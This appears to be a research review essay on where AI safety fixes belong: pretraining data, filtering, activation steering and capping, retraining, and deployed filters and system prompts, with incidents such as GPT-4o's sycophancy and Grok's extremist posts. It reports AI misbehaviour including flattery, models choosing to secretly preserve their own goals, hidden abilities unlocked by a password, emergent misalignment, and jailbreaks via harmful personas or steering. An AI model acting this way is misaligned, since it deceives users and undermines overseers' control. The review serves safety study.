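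In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave models the full set of safety data from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until the switch, the models trained on safe text only. With ordinary sampling and before fine-tuning, the models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that never switched was the least safe. With SafeBeam, the model that had the safety data from the start was the safest, both before and after fine-tuning. Probes also separated safe from harmful text best in that model, which fits the explanation that Li and colleagues propose.

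The best training for a model run alone therefore differed from the best training for one run inside this scaffold. But a model that starts on safety data earlier also sees more of it. Sam and colleagues answer that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. That is true with ordinary sampling, but with SafeBeam the earliest start did best on the standard tests, so the amount of data could explain that result as well as the timing could. The order also changed under GCG attacks, which models that switched at 20% or 60% resisted better with SafeBeam than the model with safety data from the start.

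### Removing knowledge instead of correcting behaviour

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for removing harmful text, although doing so has looked like a mistake so far. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In one version they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents, and in another they used a classifier late in training to keep some of the harmless ones.

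The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and their general knowledge did not suffer. When the researchers trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps, the filtered models still resisted learning it better than models with other safeguards did. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations on harmful topics, but not filtering.

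A scaffold could undo the filtering, though, by giving the model a search tool. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking stopped models from using such passages, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The researchers point out that a company that keeps its weights private could benefit from a filtered model's ability to use supplied text, by connecting the model to a database of sensitive material only for users it trusts.

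This is the clearest case of adding at inference what training left out. It works because the missing information is a set of facts that fit into a prompt, and the model could already read a passage and answer a question about it.

The result is consistent with the findings on toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that could not give a dangerous answer, and a model that lacks the knowledge can't give one, however it is steered. Writing an insult takes no special knowledge, so removing insults from the training data doesn't remove the ability. It mostly makes the model worse at recognizing insults in its own output, and steering and SafeBeam both depend on that recognition. Filtering therefore suits harms that require rare knowledge, but a model seems to need some exposure to common harms in training to avoid them.

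### Text about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn how to behave from descriptions of AI in their training data. The web contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down. The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights each. They trained one on ordinary data, one on data without most discussion of AI, and two on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, such as designing a successor that serves its developers or one that secretly preserves the model's own goals.

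| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. It also helped on topics the researchers had written no documents about, so the model had not simply memorised the right answers.

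The researchers then gave all four models identical fine-tuning, with supervised training and DPO, and tested them with and without a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. This prompt, the simplest kind of scaffold, reduced misaligned choices further. With both fine-tuning and the prompt, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with added documents about well-behaved AI. Fine-tuning and the prompt together lowered the ordinary model's rate by 11 percentage points, while the added documents had lowered the rate by 36 points before any fine-tuning.

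That comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, because its safety examples concerned toxicity and dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking. This mismatch may explain why the best model became slightly worse before the prompt brought it back to 9%. Tice and colleagues trained each version once, tested only choices between two written options, and say their models are too weak for realistic tests of such behaviour. The best models lost an average of two to four points across seven tests of ability.

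Adding the documents only in an extra stage of training, about 1% of the total, also produced the effect. After fine-tuning, 15.2% of the model's choices were misaligned, compared with 13.2% when it was trained on the documents throughout.

After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary data, although it had started out worse. This resembles the result of the toxicity experiment, and Tice and colleagues suggest that Li and colleagues' explanation may apply here too, namely that later training can more easily target bad behaviour that a model represents clearly. However, inserting the stories late in pretraining left models worse even after fine-tuning.

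### Traits installed by fine-tuning

Most researchers can't afford pretraining experiments, so they fine-tune a finished model to behave badly. A popular tool for studying such models is the persona vector, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced in 2025. It is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. An operator can subtract the vector while the model writes, which is ordinary activation steering. Developers can also add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, a method called preventative steering. The idea is that training won't write the trait into the weights if the vector already supplies it. Chen and colleagues recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU scores.

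Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, examined both uses on two Qwen models and a Llama model. Fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised its score from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering only partly reduced these scores. At the strongest setting, sycophancy still scored 28% in Llama and 60% and 76% in the Qwen models, and the tendency to make things up scored at least 70% in all three. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths.

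Subtracting the vector at inference reduced both traits to below 6% in every model. But the researchers steered the original models, which had little of either trait to begin with, and did not try to steer a trait out of a model that had acquired it. Their results therefore can't show which approach is more effective, even though the figures for steering look far better. The text usually stayed coherent, with scores above 89%, but coherence fell to 40% when they steered Llama strongly against making things up.

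Steering also changed untargeted behaviour. Fine-tuning on made-up answers had badly weakened the models' refusals, and harmful requests succeeded against the smaller Qwen model 72% of the time. Preventative steering against making things up cut this to 4% but reduced the trait itself only to 77%. Steering against sycophancy had small and inconsistent effects on refusals. In Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8% to 12% on one benchmark, while compliance with unsafe requests fell on another. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise. The large ones show that a vector named after one trait can mainly affect a different behaviour.

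How much steering harms a model's general ability depends on how much fine-tuning the model has had. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) measured MMLU scores while steering 11 models along directions for moral concepts. At moderate strengths, no model lost more than 2.25 points. Over the full range of strengths, the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-7B lost up to 5.2 points, while the score of Alibaba's instruction-tuned version changed by at most 0.25 points. The paper suggests that instruction tuning makes a model store information more redundantly, so steering in one direction does less damage. If so, steering does the most damage to models without instruction tuning, which are also the models that most need it.

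### Emergent misalignment

Developers who fine-tune a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, may unintentionally make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a useful test for scaffolds because the disposition is broad and researchers know exactly which training caused it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, often with recognisable meanings. They found ten features with strong control over the misbehaviour. Turning them up made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning them down reduced misalignment in versions fine-tuned on insecure code or obviously wrong advice. The same features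 controlled misbehaviour in several misaligned models.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) ran the reverse experiment. It took the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and added that difference to the original's activations during generation. The original became broadly misaligned without any change to its weights, and its harmful answers were more usable than those of the fine-tuned models. A single direction can therefore carry a broad disposition, and someone who controls a model's activations can use steering to remove its good conduct.

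The reason may be that this kind of fine-tuning adds very little that is new. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that it draws on characters the model could already represent. On that view, the training strengthened an existing character, and a scaffold can weaken it again. The paper also cautions that steering against a trait at a single layer doesn't always stop a model from acquiring it during fine-tuning.

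*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) is the most direct test of a remedy. It extracts a direction for honesty from an aligned model and uses it to restore honesty in an emergently misaligned one. Simple steering shifts the activations at every token by the same amount, even where no correction is needed. The paper's two new methods use a classifier trained to separate good from bad behaviour, and shift only the activations that fall on the bad side of its boundary. This preserved general ability better than steering every token. Most of the tests used ordinary models with a malicious system prompt, which is easier to counteract than a change in the weights.

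Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI did not protect their models from emergent misalignment. They list activation steering among the best current defences, along with inoculation prompting, which means explicitly requesting the bad behaviour during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't learn to treat it as normal.

### Capping the assistant axis

Aligned models can also drift from their trained character without any harmful fine-tuning. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded each model's average activations in each role. They subtracted the average over all the roles from the average when the model spoke as its usual self, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The position of a model's activations along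 this axis measures how much it is behaving as the assistant its developers trained.

The models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or editing, but drifted away from it in conversations with distressed users and in discussions of their own nature. In one long conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts. Harmful answers were rare near the assistant end, but a model far from it was not necessarily harmful, since playing an angel puts a model about as far away as playing a demon.

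To hold the models in place, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. At each of several layers, the program computes

new activation = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length one, h·v is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, and the program adds 2v to bring it back to 5. Capping therefore leaves activations unchanged on most ordinary text, unlike plain steering, which shifts them all.

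The researchers tested capping on prompts that get around refusals by assigning the model a harmful character. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the same questions without the character. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. If the 60% applies to those starting rates, about 26% to 36% of the prompts would still succeed. The researchers chose the layers and the cap based on results from these same tests, so capping may work less well on new attacks.

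Capping and steering can redirect a model's answers as well as suppress them. When the researchers steered the models towards the assistant end, most of the answers that changed were not refusals. A model playing an eco-extremist, asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage. That answer came from what the model had learned about how a helpful assistant responds, and no stored sentence could have supplied it.

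Lu and colleagues applied the axis to pretrained-only versions of Gemma and Llama and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering along it made the models describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. This suggests that pretraining supplied the helpful character and fine-tuning attached the idea of an AI assistant to it. Capping keeps a model close to a character it already has, so it would have nothing to restore in a model without one.

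The cap also has to fit the situation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set with English text for Qwen3-32B do not work for other languages, where the model's normal state is at a different point on the axis. A cap set in English could interfere with good answers in one language and miss bad ones in another.

### When researchers can change the weights

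Steering a model usually requires access to its internals, and anyone with that access to an open model could fine-tune it instead. More training has become cheap, so it is the obvious alternative to a steering scaffold. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The best methods reduced all ten and also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

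None of these fixes works at inference. The rules defined a method as a program that trains the model and returns new weights, so the agents could not submit a filter, a prompt or a steering vector. Some of their methods for harmful requests edited the direction associated with refusal, which is closely related to activation steering, but they wrote the change into the weights. The study did not compare training with scaffolding, so it isn't evidence that training works better.

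The rules forbade the agents to copy answers from a stronger model, and 74% of the methods built their training data at least partly from the target model's own outputs. Against sycophancy, nearly all the methods had the model produce answers that didn't give in to the user and then trained it on those. The model could therefore already produce the better behaviour, as best-of-N also requires, and training made it the default. Each training run took about half an hour on one processor. In two runs on sycophancy, the best methods closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

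### What an installed disposition may not show

A weakness of all the experiments on fine-tuned models is that the researchers put the fault there themselves. An early example is *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), in which researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a particular sentence, the password. With the password, the model was to give a strong model's answers, and without it, a weak model's. The training included prompts with wrong passwords, so that only the right one would produce the strong answers.

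Someone who got poor answers from such a model with ordinary prompts might conclude that it had reached its ceiling, even though one odd sentence would restore its full ability. Low coverage under the prompts an operator has tried therefore doesn't prove that the model can't do better. Fine-tuning is a more thorough test than prompting because it can revive abilities that no known prompt brings out. O'Brien and colleagues note that fine-tuning consistently undoes earlier attempts to suppress harmful abilities, in several hundred steps or fewer.

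But a locked model is an easy case, because the researchers know that the ability is there. Their own filtered models still lagged behind after 10,000 steps of training on the missing material, because they had no hidden ability to unlock. If a model does badly at some task, an operator can't tell from experiments with locked models whether the ability is locked or missing, and those experiments may overstate the chance of recovering it.

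Installed traits are also unusually pure. Fine-tuning on examples of a single trait pushed its score to nearly 100% in Tang and colleagues' models, and the researchers still had the original model for comparison, which makes a clean steering vector easy to compute. An ordinary chatbot's sycophancy comes from a large number of human ratings, many of which rewarded agreement when the user was right. A direction extracted from such a model may mix flattery with justified agreement, and subtracting it could make the model contradict people for no reason. The abliterated models, whose refusals researchers removed, are similarly artificial because the removal itself may have damaged their judgement.

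There is some reason to expect the results to carry over. If emergent misalignment draws on characters the model learned in pretraining, then the narrow fine-tuning exposed something that arose naturally. Unmodified models also drifted along the Assistant Axis without an attacker, and capping reduced the harm in those conversations too. However, that evidence comes from a few case studies.

A direct test would apply the same steering to a model that acquired a trait, such as sycophancy, through ordinary training and to another that acquired it from a special dataset. Tang and colleagues had both kinds of model for two traits, but at inference they steered only the ordinarily trained ones.

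## What deployed products show

Companies that run chatbots have to correct faults that nobody intended while many people are using the product, whereas researchers who fine-tune a fault into a model already know what it is. Companies can usually change a scaffold within hours, but changing the weights tends to take longer, so their choices show which faults they trust a scaffold to handle. Their accounts are weaker evidence than an experiment because a company in a hurry may change several things at once with no comparison group, and because it chooses which results to publish.

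### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt. Less than a day later, on Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

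OpenAI traces the fault to training. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The original prompt may also have contributed. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin as saying that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had since found an "antidote". The original message told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of the conversation.

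The new prompt was OpenAI's only fix for less than a day, and the company published no measurements of flattery before and after it, so the episode doesn't show that the prompt failed or that OpenAI had to replace the model. The company says the prompt was meant to mitigate much of the harm quickly. It evidently didn't consider that enough, and the older model was an easy alternative because it was ready to use. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI promised changes to both training and system prompts.

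OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company's specification for its models has an entire section on avoiding it (Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway.

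### Grok's instructions

In July 2025 a scaffold instruction caused Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to post antisemitic comments, praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI had just added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line on 8 July and said it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts.

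A few days later xAI blamed a different set of instructions. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said a software update on the night of 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Staff ran experiments to find the lines responsible. They identified instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to echo extremist posts instead of refusing to respond.

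Such experiments are a good way to isolate a scaffold's effect if the model stays the same throughout. However, xAI published no results from them, and a company that sells access to a model has reason to blame a few lines of text rather than the model.

The lines also don't fully explain the behaviour, because many models could follow an instruction to be engaging without praising Hitler. Musk, whom PC Gamer quotes, blamed a fault in the system prompt but also called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", which describes a disposition. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) concludes that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably both played a part. As with the Llama 2 models that became more biased on request, instructions pushed Grok towards the behaviour, and nothing it had learned was strong enough to prevent it.

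xAI soon had to correct a fault in the other direction, from the model to the scaffold. Its new model, Grok 4, often looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on sensitive subjects, although no official instruction told it to. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation. When a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI added a line to the prompt saying that responses "must stem from your independent analysis".

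xAI evidently regarded the revised prompt as temporary. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that the prompt included the statement that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". So the developer judged that the fault was in the weights, though the statement doesn't show how well the prompt worked in the meantime.

### A filter for weapons information

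External scaffolding has its best record against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one that filters requests and one that filters answers. The developers wrote a list of rules for what to allow and what to forbid. The rules allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but forbid one for mustard gas. The developers then used Claude to generate many sample requests and answers from the rules, and trained the classifiers on those samples.

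Anthropic tested the filters with 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the filters. The model's trained refusals stopped only 14% of the attempts, and the filters stopped about 95% of the rest. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

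The result may somewhat overstate how well the classifiers work, because Anthropic generated both the test prompts and the classifiers' training data. In a harder test, a week-long public contest, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total trying to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Nobody managed all eight in the first five days, but four people did by the end, one of them with a single method that worked on every question. Anthropic points out that contestants could see from an automatic grader when they had succeeded, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out.

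*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 successor, uses much less compute. The paper acknowledges that the earlier version's compute overhead and refusal rate had limited its practical use. As Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, a probe of the model's own activations now screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which examines the request and the answer together. If a classifier that would add 50% to the compute for an exchange checks only 2% of exchanges, it adds 1% on average. Anthropic reports an overhead of about 1% for the whole system.

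The added screening also refuses fewer harmless queries. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of them, compared with an earlier rate of 0.38%. In 198,000 attempts to break it, testers found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on every question.

Several features of the task make this possible. The forbidden content is narrow enough to describe in writing, so a program can generate thousands of labelled examples. Few ordinary conversations involve anything similar, so the filter can be strict without affecting many users. Because any refusal is acceptable, the filter can work even when the model would have answered. It doesn't depend on the model's disposition, although the newer version does need the model's activations to distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

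Flattery has none of these features. Whether "Your plan is excellent" is honest or flattering depends on the business plan, so a classifier would have to assess the plan to tell. Praise is also common in ordinary conversation, so a filter that even occasionally blocked it by mistake would annoy many users. Correctly blocking flattery would still leave the user without an assessment.

### Broader categories and a second model

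The same technique catches more legitimate requests when they look like harmful ones. In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, while Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters for cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects. When a request triggers a filter in Anthropic's apps, the apps send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user.

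Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which reports its pre-release testing, shows how much ability the filters can take away. On a test of exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its filters catch them and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

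Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic showing that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved such a switch. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% for weapons information, since a session contains many queries and some of the switches were justified. But users soon complained that harmless requests had triggered the filters. Anthropic (2026) says it put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards.

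By September, Anthropic had narrowed the cybersecurity rule. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, the filter now lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code, which attackers often lack, and a filter can check a file's type much more easily than a user's motives. The rule still blocks some people with good reasons to examine a compiled program, and Anthropic says it has accepted such errors for now to keep a wider safety margin.

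Anthropic also briefly used safeguards that were hidden from users. According to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 launched with safeguards that altered prompts or applied steering vectors, without telling users, when they asked for help developing advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and objects to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". After researchers protested, Anthropic switched to openly passing such requests to an Opus model. The episode suggests that users will accept an obvious block more readily than a secretly degraded answer, but it is not evidence that steering failed technically.

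### The same weights with and without a prompt

System cards also contain something close to a controlled experiment on prompts. For each new model, Anthropic runs the same safety tests on the bare model and on the model with the system prompt from its consumer app, claude.ai. In the September tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic left the filters off, so the difference in results should be mostly due to the prompt.

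One test used single requests that a model ought to decline or redirect. Another used long conversations in which a simulated user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm:

| Model | Harmful responses, no prompt | Harmful responses, with prompt | Self-harm conversations handled well, no prompt | Self-harm conversations handled well, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 60% | 94% |
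| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 58% | 100% |

Fable 5.1 gave more harmful responses than the other three without a prompt, and almost the fewest with one. With the prompt, its refusals of harmless requests rose only from zero to 0.34%. In conversations about child safety, its rate of appropriate responses rose from 84% to 100%. The prompt did not help with election integrity, where the rate fell from 90% to 88%, well within the margin of error.

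The gain in self-harm conversations is the most informative, because a good response there can't be a refusal and has to be supportive, avoid harmful suggestions and point the user towards human help. A prompt can therefore produce good behaviour as well as suppress bad behaviour. However, the bare model already handled 60% of these conversations well, so the prompt was building on existing good behaviour. The models with damaged refusals, on which prompts failed, had much less of it.

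These gains may be larger in Anthropic's tests than in real use. The company revised the prompt before launch to address faults that its experts had found in the model, and another Claude model played the users. The margins of error for self-harm conversations are also wide, at 14 percentage points without the prompt and 7 with it for Fable 5.1. The prompts may differ between models, so the table can't show which model responds best to the same instructions.

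Some faults persisted despite the system prompt. In June Anthropic found that Fable 5 suggested substitutes for self-harm that have no proven benefit, applied diagnoses that users had not mentioned, and sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope. New instructions in the prompt made the first two less common. The third was "less responsive to system prompt steering", and Anthropic said it would consider addressing it in training.

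Three months later, Fable 5.1 without added instructions was less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm, but it still tended to validate self-harm as a way to cope. Anthropic added more instructions, which again only partly worked. Anthropic doesn't say whether it had trained the new model against either fault, so the second may have persisted because retraining failed or because nobody tried it.

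Something similar happened with advice on illegal drugs. In June, Anthropic used Fable 5's prompt to tell it to withhold details such as doses, and said that training this distinction into the model was a priority. In September, drugs still accounted for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 without its prompt and Opus 5, and the prompt still corrected much of the problem. A prompt written as a quick fix for one model can therefore still be needed for the next.

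### Protection that stays behind

A correction in the weights is present wherever the model runs, but a scaffold protects only the products that include it. Developers who connect to Claude directly don't get the claude.ai prompt, though Anthropic encourages them to write a similar one. If they don't, their users would get the model without the prompt, which handled 60% of the self-harm conversations well.

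A classifier's low error rate doesn't matter if nobody has switched the classifier on, and this applies inside a company too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that contractors' conversations had run without the biological classifiers. A few contractors also exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which they could use for about two weeks with no biological filter blocking its answers.

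### What companies filter and what they retrain

The companies' choices partly match the distinction between suppressing a bad output and supplying a good one. They used filters against weapons information, cyberattacks and hate speech, where the user can get a refusal, an older model's answer or nothing. For flattery, deference to Musk and poor emotional support, which call for a better answer, they changed the prompt and then restored earlier weights, or promised or considered different ones. None reported using a filter to make a model less sycophantic.

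The match is imperfect because prompts do some of both jobs. They raised the quality of Claude's answers about self-harm without retraining and cut its harmful responses to single requests. Training also does both jobs. Without filters or prompts, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.7% of harmful requests, so the filters and prompts added to refusals the model had already learned. A company may want a filter for the gravest harms however well the training has worked, because even a rare failure could be a disaster.

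Some of the division may also come from what companies chose to look for. When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o, it could block a launch over the results of its tests for malicious use. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and it had no launch test for sycophancy. Developers had also spent years collecting examples of dangerous requests, which filters need for training.
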